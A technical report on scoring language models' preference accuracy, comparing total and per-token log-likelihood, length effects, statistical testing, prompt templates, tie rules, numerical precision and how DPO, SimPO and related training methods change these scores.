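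RewardBench pairs often have a checkable right answer, while AlpacaFarm records annotators' opinions, which often differ. Comparing Li's results with other RewardBench results also needs care, because Li's 5,120 pairs outnumber the 2,985 in the benchmark's four main sections and so probably include pairs that Lambert and colleagues filtered out. Li also counts every pair equally, whereas RewardBench averages over sections.

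The two datasets also differ in response length, since Lambert and colleagues aimed for chosen responses no longer than the rejected ones. If every pair met that aim, switching from the sum to the average could never raise accuracy, so Li's figures would be lower bounds on accuracy by the sum.

In 250 of the safety pairs, the chosen response answers a harmless question and the rejected one refuses. Total log-likelihood is likely to score the refusal higher in these pairs because it is shorter.

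The choice between sum and average should hardly affect code pairs, since the two programs often differ by only a token or two. If the correct program has 200 tokens and the buggy one 199, the sum and the average disagree only when the two log-likelihoods are within about 0.5% of each other. Code makes up 984 of the 2,985 pairs, and Li finds high accuracy there, so part of the improvement with size would probably remain with the sum. However, Li warns that the raw and normalized scores need not agree.

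### The average has a length preference of its own

*REFA* (Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues, 2024) found that for the base versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, the average negative log-likelihood per token on UltraFeedback falls as responses get longer. This is plausible, since later tokens have more context to help predict them. Dividing the total by length therefore still leaves some effect of length in these models' scores on this dataset.

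On data with this trend, the average favours long responses, so it would tend to overstate a model's accuracy where the chosen response is usually longer and understate it where the chosen response is usually shorter. The sum errs in the opposite direction. The accuracy a model would have on responses of equal length may therefore lie between the two figures, but this is not guaranteed.

The trend doesn't always hold. A score that favoured long text should do well on SHP's test split, where longer comments seem to win about three quarters of the time. But all 14 models that Chen and colleagues tested get less than 50% there by average per-token likelihood, though all 14 get more than 50% on the training split.

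### One extra token can decide a comparison

Grammar tests isolate the effect of length better than preference data, because the two sentences in a pair are nearly identical. BLiMP, a widely used English benchmark, compares sentences such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". *Under the Influence* gives both scores for a model trained on 5.6 billion tokens and for the original GPT-2 medium, which has the same architecture:

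| BLiMP test | 5.6B-token model, sum (%) | 5.6B-token model, average (%) | GPT-2 medium, sum (%) | GPT-2 medium, average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexives (himself, herself) | 75.0 | 62.1 | 68.6 | 68.6 |
| Negative polarity (any, ever) | 72.2 | 81.6 | 74.6 | 70.9 |
| Quantifiers after "there are" | 98.1 | 98.1 | 98.5 | 98.5 |

Changing the score reverses the models' ranking on both of the first two tests, but in opposite directions. The reflexive result comes from the newer model's tokenizer, which splits "himself" into two tokens and keeps the other reflexives whole. GPT-2's accuracy is the same under both scores, which suggests that its tokenizer gives both sentences the same length. So the average puts GPT-2 ahead partly because the newer model's tokenizer splits "himself".

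Negative polarity items are words like "anymore" that normally need a negation, as in "I'm not playing anymore". In the pairs that test these words, an extra word can let a model pass spuriously when scored by the average. On a smaller set of 100 such pairs, the 5.6B-token model gets 86% by the sum and 99% by the average. A second model, trained without sentences that contain this construction, gets 54% by the sum but still 91% by the average.

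The sum has the opposite problem on the same pairs. A model trained on only 68 million tokens saw the construction in training, but it gets 34% by the sum and 81% by the average. The 34% is low partly because the extra word reduces the total likelihood of the sentence that contains it.

The effect is strongest when the text being scored is very short. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) compares two-token singular verbs with their one-token plural forms, scoring only the verb. After early training, the singular always has the higher average per-token likelihood, even when the subject is plural, because the second token of a verb is usually easy to predict from the first. Accuracy by this average would therefore be 100% when the singular is correct and 0% when the plural is.

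A conclusion is more reliable if it holds under both total and per-token likelihood. In *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models*, Babarytskyi, Babarytskyi and Savanevych (2026) tested 19 models on 1,444 sentence pairs. Ukrainian names have a special form for addressing someone, the vocative, which is on average 0.46 tokens longer than the basic form.

| Ukrainian test | Accuracy by sum (%) | Accuracy by average (%) |
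|---|---|---|
| Subject and verb agreement | 95.1 | 88.6 |
| Adjective agreement | 86.9 | 82.2 |
| Numeral and noun agreement | 84.5 | 83.9 |
| Verb government (the case a verb requires) | 76.8 | 66.4 |
| Phrases copied from Russian | 77.3 | 64.9 |
| Vocative | 15.3 | 32.3 |

Averaging over tokens doubles accuracy on the vocative and lowers it on everything else, but vocative accuracy stays well below 50%, so length explains only part of the failure. One model with further training on Ukrainian gets 95.0% on the vocative by the average, which Babarytskyi and colleagues take as decisive evidence against a measurement artefact. That conclusion depends on this model's tokenizer splitting names much as the other models' tokenizers do.

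Averaging is more useful when the sentences aren't near-copies of each other. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) pools grammatical and ungrammatical sentences and measures how often a random grammatical one outscores a random ungrammatical one. The average and a variant that also corrects for word frequency are among the best scores, but no score exceeds 75%. On matched pairs, the same models reach about 80%. Responses to the same prompt fall between these two designs because they share a topic but little wording.

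One can also divide the sum by something between 1 and the number of tokens. *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022) includes a score that divides by $((5+T)/6)^{0.8}$, which grows more slowly than $T$. Dividing by $T^a$ gives the sum when $a = 0$ and the average when $a = 1$. In the earlier example, with responses of 120 and 80 tokens, the chosen response scores higher for any $a$ above about 0.51. No theory determines which $a$ is right, and the best value could well differ between datasets.

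### What multiple-choice tests do about length

Researchers who test models on multiple-choice questions have faced the choice between total and per-token likelihood for years. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) lists dividing by the number of tokens or bytes, and using pointwise mutual information, as alternatives to the raw sum of token log-likelihoods.

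Preference researchers could divide by bytes or characters, which would keep the divisor the same for every model regardless of its tokenizer. "Himself" and "herself" have seven letters each, so a per-character average would rank sentences that differ only in those two words the same way the sum does.

Papers do not share a single scoring convention. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) uses the raw sum for BLiMP, a per-character average for ARC-Easy, HellaSwag and three other tests, and mutual information for another three. In *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026), per-character scores often do better than per-token scores on HellaSwag and PIQA, but the reverse is true for some models. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) treats normalization as a setting that researchers must choose when they benchmark a base model.

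Summing token log-probabilities gives clearly higher accuracy than averaging them on BEAR, a factual test. The model completes statements about facts such as a person's place of birth, with 5 to 60 possible answers for each. A fact counts as known only if the right answer ranks first in all three wordings of the statement. In *Under the Influence*, a model trained on Wikipedia scores 20.5% with the sum and 7.9% with the average, and GPT-2 medium scores 18.3% and 5.1% on the same facts.

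Names that span several tokens can explain much of this. Suppose the six tokens before the answer in a statement about the capital of France have a total log-probability of −12. "Paris" is one token with a log-probability of −2, and "Stockholm" is two tokens with −3 and −0.1. "Paris" gives the higher total, −14 against −15.1, but "Stockholm" gives the higher per-token average, −1.89 against −2.00, because its second token is almost certain after the first.

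*Graph Memory Transformer (GMT)* (2026) reports both raw and normalized accuracy on ARC-Easy so that neither is treated as definitive when the answers differ in length. Reporting both takes little extra computation because they use the same token probabilities. Li could have added the total without running the models again if the response lengths were saved.

### The case against the average

Adding text to a response raises its average log-likelihood per token whenever the added tokens are, on average, more predictable than the existing ones. For example, a 20-token answer with an average of −1.5 has a sum of −30. Appending 30 tokens that repeat the answer, with an average of −0.2, lowers the sum to −36 but raises the average to −0.72. The padded answer then has a higher average than a better answer at −1.0, although the repetition adds no information. Stock phrases and polite endings can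 have the same effect.

Chen and colleagues object that nobody knows how to sample from the length-normalized likelihood. There may not even be a distribution to sample from. Sampling from a score requires rescaling it so that the values for all possible responses add up to one. In a model with two equally likely tokens, ignoring the token that ends a response, every response has a per-token probability of 0.5, whatever its length. The scores of the $2^T$ responses of length $T$ therefore add up to $2^{T-1}$. The total over all lengths is infinite, so no rescaling works.

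Limiting response length makes the total finite but gives a strange distribution. With 50,000 equally likely tokens, only about one in 50,000 samples would be shorter than the maximum length. A real model's probabilities are far from uniform, but the number of possible responses still grows very quickly with length.

One can also use the average to choose among finished texts, by generating several responses normally and keeping the one with the highest average. The sum has an exact interpretation, as the log-probability that the model produces that exact text, but this is less useful than it sounds. In the earlier example, the response with the higher sum has a log-likelihood of −88, so the model would produce it less than once in $10^{38}$ attempts. We learn little about the answers users will see from knowing which of two such texts is likelier.

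## Sampling error, ties and prompt format

Many of the differences in the last two sections are only a point or two. Whether such a gap could be noise depends on the number of pairs and on how often the two scores or models disagree. Papers also differ in settings they often leave unstated, such as the prompt template and the treatment of ties, and one of these can change accuracy by almost five points.

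### How many pairs are enough

Li uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound the sampling error. If $K$ pairs are independent draws from the distribution $P$, then

$$\Pr\left(|\hat{A} - A_M(P)| \ge \varepsilon\right) \le 2e^{-2K\varepsilon^2}$$

Setting the right-hand side to 5% and solving for $K$ gives the number of pairs that guarantees an error below $\varepsilon$ with 95% confidence. The last column instead uses the normal approximation at a true accuracy of 50%, where the sampling error is largest.

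| Error (points) | Pairs needed, Hoeffding | Pairs needed, normal approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 185 | 97 |
| 5 | 738 | 385 |
| 2 | 4,612 | 2,401 |

Hoeffding's bound is cautious because it holds for every sample size and every true accuracy. With Li's 5,120 pairs, it gives a margin of error of 1.90 points. Li also computed bootstrap intervals by repeatedly redrawing 5,120 pairs with replacement and recalculating the accuracy. These intervals extend only 1.16 to 1.34 points either side of the measured accuracy.

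Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a simple average over many questions, because the standard error is $\sqrt{\hat{A}(1-\hat{A})/K}$ when each answer is either right or wrong. Multiplying this by 1.96 gives 1.15 points for Li's most accurate model and 1.33 for the least accurate, almost the same as the bootstrap values.

Chen and colleagues sampled 1,000 examples per dataset, so an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about 3 points either way. On AlpacaFarm, four chat models get 53 to 54% when scored by the average, which is barely distinguishable from guessing, and 40 to 42% when scored by the sum, which is clearly worse than guessing.

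Lambert and colleagues give no error bars. RewardBench weights its sections equally, so the 358 Chat pairs count as much as the 1,431 Reasoning pairs. With this weighting, an overall score near 65% has a sampling error of about 2 points. The 14 DPO models scored without a reference are about half a point apart on average, so much of their exact order could be noise, but the average drop of 11.6 points from removing the reference is too large to be noise.

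All these formulas assume independent pairs. RewardBench's 984 code pairs consist of 164 problems, each in six programming languages, and a model that misses a bug in Java may well miss it in Go. Miller's correction for such clusters raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points on MGSM, which has the same 250 mathematics questions in ten languages. On a reading test with many questions per passage, it tripled the standard error. If a model's six results on each RewardBench problem always matched, the code pairs would give as much information as 164 independent pairs, and the standard error would be 2.4 times what the formulas give.

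### Comparing two scores on the same pairs

The confidence intervals for two scores' accuracies can overlap even when the accuracies differ by more than chance, because both intervals include variation that the scores share. For example, a test set with many hard pairs lowers both accuracies but doesn't change the difference between them.

Let $b$ be the number of pairs that only the first score ranks correctly and $c$ the number that only the second does. Their accuracies differ by $(b - c)/K$, so pairs on which both are right or both are wrong have no effect on the difference. McNemar's test, which Babarytskyi and colleagues use to compare scoring methods and models, asks whether $b$ and $c$ are further apart than fair coin tosses would make them:

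$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b - c| - 1)^2}{b + c}$$

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. If $b + c$ is small, one can compute the coin-toss probabilities exactly, as *MameLoshnLM* (2026) does to compare two models on Yiddish.

Suppose a model ranks 1,860 of 3,000 pairs correctly by the average (62%) and 1,800 by the sum (60%). Treating these as results from two separate test sets gives a difference of 2 points with an error of 2.5, which is not significant. The paired result depends on how often the scores disagree:

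| | Scores disagree on 300 pairs | Scores disagree on 1,200 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 1,680 | 1,230 |
| Only the average right | 180 | 630 |
| Only the sum right | 120 | 570 |
| Both wrong | 1,020 | 570 |
| McNemar's $\chi^2$ | 11.6 | 2.9 |
| 95% interval for the difference (points) | 0.9 to 3.1 | −0.3 to 4.3 |

The same two accuracies are strong evidence of a difference in one case and weak evidence in the other, and readers can't tell which case applies from the published percentages alone.

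When the test compares the sum with the average, a significant advantage for the average may have more to do with the test set than with the model. The average picks the longer response whenever the two scores disagree, so an advantage means that the chosen response was the longer one in more than half of the disagreements.

The same paired test can compare two models under one score. Li's 0.5B instruction-tuned model ranks 52 more pairs correctly than its base version, but Li is cautious about this gap because the intervals overlap. The gap would be significant under a paired test if the two models disagree on fewer than about 680 of the 5,120 pairs, which seems possible for two versions of the same model.

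Showing that a change of score reverses the order of two models requires a significant lead for one model under the first score and for the other under the second. Searching a leaderboard for reversals requires still stronger evidence. Fourteen models form 91 pairs, so even if all the models were equally good, about four or five comparisons would be significant at the 5% level by chance. The simplest correction divides 5% by 91, which lowers the threshold to 0.00055. The first case in the table, with a p-value of 0.0007, would narrowly miss it. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) fits one statistical model to all the systems at once, allowing for shared questions and clusters.

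### Why mean margins are hard to compare

Some papers also report the mean margin, but its scale depends on the score. In the earlier pair with responses of 120 and 80 tokens, the margin is −20 by the sum, 0.20 by the average, 1 by the reference ratio and −0.025 by the per-token ratio. For a finished policy, the mean implicit-reward margin is also proportional to $\beta$.

A few pairs can also dominate the mean margin. If nine margins are −1 and one is 20, the mean is 1.1 although the accuracy is 10%. Li warns that rare tokens, length differences and very improbable responses can produce such extreme margins, and suggests clipping the margins or using a robust mean.

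Li's own results suggest that this happens even with the average. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the mean margin is 0.35, and the width of its bootstrap interval implies a standard deviation of about 1.0. Normally distributed margins with that mean and standard deviation would give an accuracy of 64%, but the measured accuracy is 77%. A minority of very large margins would explain the mismatch.

A large range of margins also increases the number of pairs needed to estimate the mean margin. Under Hoeffding's inequality, that number grows with the square of the range. If margins span 2 units, 738 pairs are enough to keep the error below 0.1 with 95% confidence. If they span 200, as sums over long responses easily can, the same guarantee takes about 7.4 million pairs.

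### The chat template

Developers of chat models wrap each message in a chat template, a fixed set of markers that shows where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. Li's main results use plain prompts so that base and instruction-tuned models receive identical input. An appendix repeats the test with Qwen's template:

| Qwen2.5 model | Accuracy, plain (%) | Accuracy, template (%) | Mean margin, plain | Mean margin, template |
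|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B base | 69.3 | 68.9 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| 3B Instruct | 72.3 | 77.2 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| 7B base | 72.6 | 73.2 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| 7B Instruct | 77.1 | 77.8 | 0.35 | 0.69 |

For the 7B Instruct model, the mean margin roughly doubles while accuracy rises by 0.8 points, or 40 pairs. Li gives no intervals for the template results, and a net gain of 40 pairs could be noise if the template changed the outcome on more than about 400 pairs.

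The 3B Instruct model gains 4.9 points, or 248 pairs, with the template. This gain would be significant even if the template had changed the outcome on all 5,120 pairs. Li correctly concludes that the instruction-tuned model stays ahead of its base version at every size, but the advantage at 3B grows from 3.0 to 8.3 points. The prompt format alone, with the score unchanged, also moves the 3B Instruct model from 0.3 points behind the 7B base model to 3.9 points ahead.

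The chat template is the better choice for measuring how a chat model behaves in use, because the model normally generates its replies within one. Comparing two models on identical text is unfair if one of them was rarely trained on text in that format.

### Ties

With the template, Li finds exact ties on 0.33% to 1.00% of pairs, or 17 to 51 pairs, and counts them as wrong. The 0.5B base model has the highest tie rate and scores 61.5% under this rule. It would score 62.0% if ties got half credit and 62.5% if they counted as correct. Li doesn't explain the ties. Cutting off long responses is one possible cause, since two programs that differ only after the cut would get the same score.

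The rule for counting ties matters far more when a model gives ratings. *IRPM* (2026) trains a language model to rate responses and reports ties on 8.2% of pairs on average, counting each as half correct. In *IdeaReward* (2026), which tests how well models judge research ideas, evaluators restricted to whole-number ratings often tie on more than 40 to 60% of comparisons, while the paper's own reward models tie on about 1% or less. If a judge is right on 35% of pairs, wrong on 15% and tied on 50%, its accuracy is 35% when ties count as wrong, 60% when they count as half right and 85% when they count as right. Comparing such a judge with a likelihood score tells us little unless ties are counted the same way for both.

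Ties can also receive partial credit when there are more than two responses. In published item-level results for RewardBench 2, the four-response benchmark by Malik and colleagues, ties score 0.5, 0.33 or 0.25 and make up about 2% of rows.

### Numerical precision

Researchers often run models in BF16, a 16-bit number format with two to three significant digits. Between 64 and 128, it can represent only multiples of 0.5, and between 512 and 1,024 only multiples of 4. Saving log-likelihoods of −599 and −601 in this format would round both to −600 and create a tie.

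The reference-ratio score is especially sensitive to rounding because it is a small difference between large numbers. In the earlier pair, all four log-likelihoods are between −88 and −117, and the reference-ratio margin is 1. Rounding each log-likelihood to the nearest 0.5 can shift that margin by as much as 1.

In *Reliable Evaluation Protocol for Low-Precision Retrieval*, Yang, Jang and colleagues (2025) found that this kind of rounding reversed the ranking of two search models. In BF16, the first model appeared to beat the second by 75.0 to 74.5 on a standard measure of ranking quality. Averaging over all ways of breaking the ties put the first model behind, at 68.4 to 74.2. Computing only the final score in 32 bits removed most of the ties and gave 73.4 to 74.3. Search scores are more vulnerable than log-likelihoods because many of them are squeezed between 0 and 1, but the same remedy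 takes just as little computation for preference pairs.

Errors from earlier layers remain and can vary from run to run. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran the same prompts 50 times in BF16 alongside varying sets of other prompts. Token probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 hardly moved. Even small changes near 0 can matter for likelihood scores, though, because these use logarithms. A change in probability from 0.0010 to 0.0011 adds about 0.1 to the log-likelihood. Fu and colleagues also found that the underlying logits varied about as much for improbable tokens as for others.

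Errors of this size should only affect pairs that are nearly tied. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) shows larger effects on generated answers, which vary with GPU type, GPU count and batch size, but much less in 32 bits. But one changed token in a generated answer can alter everything after it, which cannot happen when a model scores a fixed response. *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference* (2026) holds the text fixed for this reason when it measures 16-bit errors against a 32-bit run.

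Overflow is a more drastic failure. When Babarytskyi and colleagues ran 12B Gemma 3 models in FP16, another 16-bit format, every log-probability was "not a number", so they switched to 32 bits. In most programming languages, any greater-than comparison with such a value is false, so a script that doesn't check for it would record every pair as wrong and report 0% accuracy.

### The end token and the length count

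A model ends its response by producing a special end token. If this token is left out of the score, the summed log-likelihood measures the probability that a response starts with the given text. Including the token changes this to the probability that the given text is the whole response. For a response that breaks off mid-sentence, where the model might give the end token a probability of 0.001, including it lowers the sum by about 7 nats.

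Including the end token changes the average log-probability mostly for short responses. A 9-token response with a total log-probability of −9 averages −1.00, and a 100-token response with a total of −95 averages −0.95, so the longer one scores higher. If each also has an end token with a probability close to 1, the averages become about −0.90 and −0.94, and the shorter one scores higher. Li doesn't say whether the length includes this token.

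Tokenizers raise a similar problem. *Beyond Metrics* (2024) notes that two models can give every text the same log-likelihood and still have different per-token scores. This changes a preference ranking only if the ratio of the two responses' token counts differs between tokenizers. In the earlier pair, the chosen response averages −0.90 per token and the rejected response −1.10. A tokenizer that splits numbers into single digits might count 100 tokens in the rejected response instead of 80, which would raise that response's average to −0.88 and reverse the ranking.

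*TokEval* (2026) divides by bytes to avoid this problem, but warns that if a text is truncated and the model scores only part of it, dividing by the full byte length makes the loss look too small. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) objects that a per-byte score still depends on the tokenizer, because the tokenizer affects the total log-likelihood. Both are right, because dividing by bytes guarantees that two models with identical log-likelihoods get identical rankings but can't undo the tokenizer's influence on what the model learned.

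### What to report

To reproduce a preference accuracy, a reader needs:

- the exact policy and reference model, and the numerical precision used to run them and add up the scores
- the formula for the score, including what it divides by and whether the end token counts
- the prompt template and the length at which long responses are cut off
- the version of the dataset, the number of pairs left after filtering, and the weight of each section
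- the rule for ties and the share of pairs that tied

A standard error that accounts for related pairs shows how precise the accuracy estimate is. A comparison of two scores or models should also report $b$ and $c$.

Publishing results for each pair is better still. Babarytskyi and colleagues released theirs for all 19 models, so others can recompute every figure without a GPU. For each preference pair, six numbers are enough: the log-likelihoods of both responses under the policy and the reference model, and the two token counts. A reader can use these to calculate any of the likelihood-based scores in this report, apply another tie rule and run the paired tests. Only a different template, precision or reference model would require running a model again.

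## Which score moves when a model is trained on preferences

DPO's loss depends only on the implicit reward, so training improves that score directly. The policy's own likelihood may or may not improve as well. Chen and colleagues tested this by training GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on HH-RLHF, using three random seeds for each model.

### Few likelihood rankings change

They sorted 1,000 training pairs by whether the reference model and the policy being trained each ranked them correctly by likelihood. In the Pythia run they show in most detail, the loss fell and the implicit-reward margins grew throughout training, except on pairs whose ranking went from right to wrong. But at the lowest validation loss, where developers would normally stop training, the policy had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model misranked. Training mostly widened the margin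 on pairs that the model already ranked correctly.

Ranking accuracy did not rise substantially until well past that point, when the validation loss was climbing. The pairs came from the training set, so these late corrections are probably memorization.

The gain before that point must have been small. The 14 models in Chen and colleagues' wider comparison ranked about 46% of HH-RLHF test pairs correctly by summed log-likelihood. If the reference model started from a similar level, correcting 10% of the pairs it ranked incorrectly would add about five percentage points, minus any loss on pairs it had ranked correctly.

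Chen and colleagues conclude that DPO's objective is badly suited to producing high ranking accuracy, as their Theorem 4.1 would suggest. But length may explain a good part of the result. They define ranking accuracy by total likelihood, so the chosen response is probably the longer one in many of the misranked pairs. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, give an idea of how large this effect can be on UltraFeedback. When they counted only as many tokens from each response as the shorter one has, Llama2-13B-Chat's average margin rose by 19.7 nats on pairs with a longer chosen response and fell by 14.0 nats on pairs with a shorter one.

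At $\beta = 0.1$, the loss must be very low to overcome a deficit of 20, so a policy could learn a good deal about helpfulness without reversing the ranking of such a pair. Repeating the count with average log-likelihood per token would help distinguish a failure to learn preferences from a failure to overcome length.

### How both responses can lose likelihood

The DPO loss can fall while both responses lose likelihood, and a single step of gradient descent on one pair shows how. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of $\log \pi(y_w \mid x)$ and $\log \pi(y_l \mid x)$ with respect to the model's parameters. DPO moves the parameters a short way along $g_w - g_l$. If the positive number $k$ combines the step size with the weight of the pair, the changes are approximately

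$$\Delta \log \pi(y_w \mid x) = k\left(\|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l\right)$$

$$\Delta \log \pi(y_l \mid x) = k\left(g_w \cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2\right)$$

$$\Delta m = k\,\|g_w - g_l\|^2$$

The margin $m$ never shrinks, but the chosen response becomes less likely whenever $g_w \cdot g_l$ exceeds $\|g_w\|^2$. This happens only when the rejected response's gradient is the larger of the two and the gradients point in similar directions, as they tend to when the responses share much of their text. With $\|g_w\|^2 = 1$, $\|g_l\|^2 = 4$, $g_w \cdot g_l = 1.5$ and $k = 1$, the log-likelihood falls by 0.5 for the chosen response and by 2.5 for the rejected one, so the margin grows by 2.

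When training makes both responses in a pair less likely, the probability they lose goes to other responses. Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, imagine a prompt with three possible responses, to which the reference model gives probabilities of 0.4 (A), 0.3 (B) and 0.3 (C). In the only training pair, B is preferred to A. If training leaves A at 0.25 and B at 0.20, A has kept 62.5% of its probability and B has kept 67%, so the implicit reward correctly ranks B first. But A is still more likely than B, so the likelihood ranks them wrongly. C, which no annotator looked at, has risen from 0.3 to 0.55.

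Im and colleagues blame the normalizer $Z(x)$, which cancels out of DPO's loss. This diagnosis is doubtful, because a softmax model's probabilities add up to one at every point in training, whatever the loss contains. What the loss lacks is any term for how much probability the two responses keep between them. Their remedy supplies one:

$$\lambda \left( \log \frac{\bar\pi(y_w \mid x) + \bar\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x) + \bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \right)^2$$

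Here $\bar\pi$ is the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty therefore holds a per-token quantity steady rather than the probability of the two full responses, which is close to zero when they are long. They add the penalty to a length-normalized version of DPO and call the result N-DPO. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback, the likelihood of the chosen responses fell under DPO but stayed about the same under N-DPO.

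In token-level measurements of DPO training, most tokens' log-probabilities changed by less than 2.5 in either direction, but the token that fell the most in a response typically lost about 10, which makes it about 22,000 times less likely. One such token is enough to make the whole response far less likely, even if its other tokens hardly change.

A rough calculation from their tables for two other models suggests that a small share of tokens accounts for most of the net fall in log-likelihood. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, the 4.9% of tokens whose log-likelihood fell by more than 2 account for about 68% of it. In OLMo-7B-SFT, 1.8% of tokens account for about the same share. Full stops, line breaks and words such as "the" are common among these tokens. This could explain why the text a model writes can improve while the likelihood of the chosen responses falls. However, the tables don't separate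 chosen from rejected responses, and training is meant to lower the likelihood of the rejected ones.

Im and colleagues explain the concentration by noting that a token's contribution to the gradient is $\nabla \pi / \pi$, and they infer that a token with a tiny probability will dominate. But the gradient of a softmax probability is proportional to that probability, so most of the effect cancels. At the logits, the gradient's size is about 1 for a token with probability 0.001 and about 0.01 for one with probability 0.99. Unlikely tokens do get larger updates than near-certain ones, but only by a factor of about 100.

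It is also unclear how well the penalty prevents these losses in general. In Mistral, the average token lost 0.30 under DPO and 0.48 under N-DPO. In OLMo, it lost 0.16 and 0.38. N-DPO used about three times DPO's learning rate in both models, so the penalty may have helped without fully offsetting the larger updates.

Forcing the chosen response's likelihood up does not seem to solve the problem. Im and colleagues also tested DPOP, a DPO variant designed to keep that likelihood from falling. They used AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 Turbo typically judges a model's answers to 805 questions against a stronger model's answers. The length-controlled win rate, which corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers, was lower for DPOP than for DPO on all three models, at 18.2% against 23.7% for Mistral, 15.9% against 21.7% for Llama and 4.4% against 9.0% for OLMo.

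### Should training use the score behind generation?

Language models generate text without a reference model, and *SimPO* argues that the score used in training should match the one that guides generation. It proposes the average log-likelihood per token, which it regards as roughly that score. DPO's implicit reward often ranks responses differently from this average. In almost half of the UltraFeedback training pairs that a DPO-trained model's implicit reward ranked correctly, the rejected response had the higher average log-likelihood.

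That count combines the effects of two changes, because moving from the implicit reward to the average log-likelihood removes the reference model and also divides by length. A third column for the total log-likelihood would show how many of the disagreements come from each change.

The argument is also stronger for dropping the reference model than for averaging. Chat models usually generate by sampling one token at a time, which doesn't involve dividing by the length of the response. Beam search keeps several partial responses and often ranks them by average log-probability, and *SimPO* cites that practice.

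The practical case for averaging is much stronger. If the score is the total log-likelihood and the chosen response is longer, training has to inflate the probability of long text until the chosen response scores higher than the rejected one. The next table shows results for the same loss with total instead of average log-likelihood, and for a version without SimPO's target margin, a constant by which the chosen response's score has to exceed the rejected one's. Arena-Hard is a set of 500 mostly technical questions, with answers also judged by GPT-4 Turbo.

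| Training method | Mistral-Base, AlpacaEval 2 (%) | Mistral-Base, Arena-Hard (%) | Mistral-Instruct, AlpacaEval 2 (%) | Mistral-Instruct, Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1 | 10.4 | 26.8 | 16.3 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 16.6 | 32.1 | 21.0 |
| SimPO, no target margin | 16.8 | 11.7 | 30.9 | 20.5 |
| SimPO, total log-likelihood | 11.9 | 9.4 | 19.1 | 16.3 |

Models trained on total log-likelihood wrote long, repetitive text. The rank correlation between a response's length and its average log-likelihood was 0.82 for the model trained on totals, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO.

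DPO also uses total log-likelihoods, but the reference model's total falls with length too, so subtracting it cancels much of the length effect. A method without a reference model needs another way to correct for length. CPO, which trains on the policy's total log-likelihood and adds a term for imitating the chosen response, scored 3 to 11 points below DPO on AlpacaEval 2 in all four of *SimPO*'s settings.

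The table also shows that SimPO's lead over DPO comes only partly from the score. Without the target margin, its lead on AlpacaEval 2 falls from 6.4 points to 1.7 for Mistral-Base and from 5.3 to 4.1 for Mistral-Instruct. Averaging doesn't guarantee a good result. RRHF, an older method that also compares average log-likelihoods but uses a different loss, did worse than DPO in all four settings.

A reference model does less to keep the policy from drifting than the usual objection to SimPO suggests, because DPO's loss depends only on the margin between two responses. As the three-response example shows, both can lose probability without raising the loss. *SimPO* acknowledges that without a reference model, a model could in principle reach a low loss and still degenerate. In practice, the policy stayed reasonably close to its starting point, which the paper attributes to a small learning rate,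 varied training data and the robustness of pretrained models.

Later comparisons partly support the reply. Liu and colleagues found SimPO ahead of DPO in only three of six settings and suspect that the missing reference model makes SimPO unstable. But they ran SimPO with a single choice of constants, whereas the *SimPO* paper tuned every method. Im and colleagues found SimPO ahead by 2.7 points for Mistral and 5.0 for Llama, but behind by 3.8 for OLMo. SimPO has a higher length-controlled win rate than DPO in nine of the 13 settings across these three papers.

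In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) varied how much ordinary fine-tuning a model received before preference training. With 1 to 5% of the usual fine-tuning data, DPO and IPO, which both use a reference model, did better than the other methods. This fits the idea that the reference matters most when the starting model is weak and preference updates can disrupt it more.

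The choice of reference model seems to matter less. In *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs*, Wu and Echarghaoui (2025) trained a 0.5B Qwen model against each of seven references, which came from five model families and had 0.5B to 14B parameters. On the safety dataset SafeRLHF, training with any of six of these references alone beat every method they tried for combining several. They conclude that the choice matters little and that the reference mainly keeps the output grammatically coherent. But each run used only 5,000 pairs and 100 to 200 updates, so the policy had little time to drift.

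This is consistent with Lambert and colleagues' finding that a wrong reference model reduces accuracy to about chance. They subtracted the reference model's log-likelihood when scoring. Wu and Echarghaoui used the reference model only in training and measured accuracy by the policy's average log-likelihood, so their final score did not include the reference model's log-likelihood.

### Correcting for length while keeping the reference

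Length-normalized DPO trains on the per-token reference ratio. *Limite 1B* (Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues, 2026), a technical report on a small mathematics model, describes a length-normalized DPO stage with 140 updates of 128 pairs each. In each pair, a 32B model wrote the chosen solution and a 0.6B model wrote the rejected one. This stage came after distillation from a larger model and before several rounds of reinforcement learning and fine-tuning, so the final model's 94% on the AIME 2026 mathematics competition is weak evidence about the choice of score.

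Their $\beta$ of 5 is fifty times the common value of 0.1, because it multiplies a per-token average instead of a total. For two responses of 5,000 tokens each, it has the same effect as a $\beta$ of 0.001 on the total ratio. Settings for the two versions of DPO therefore can't be compared without knowing the response lengths.

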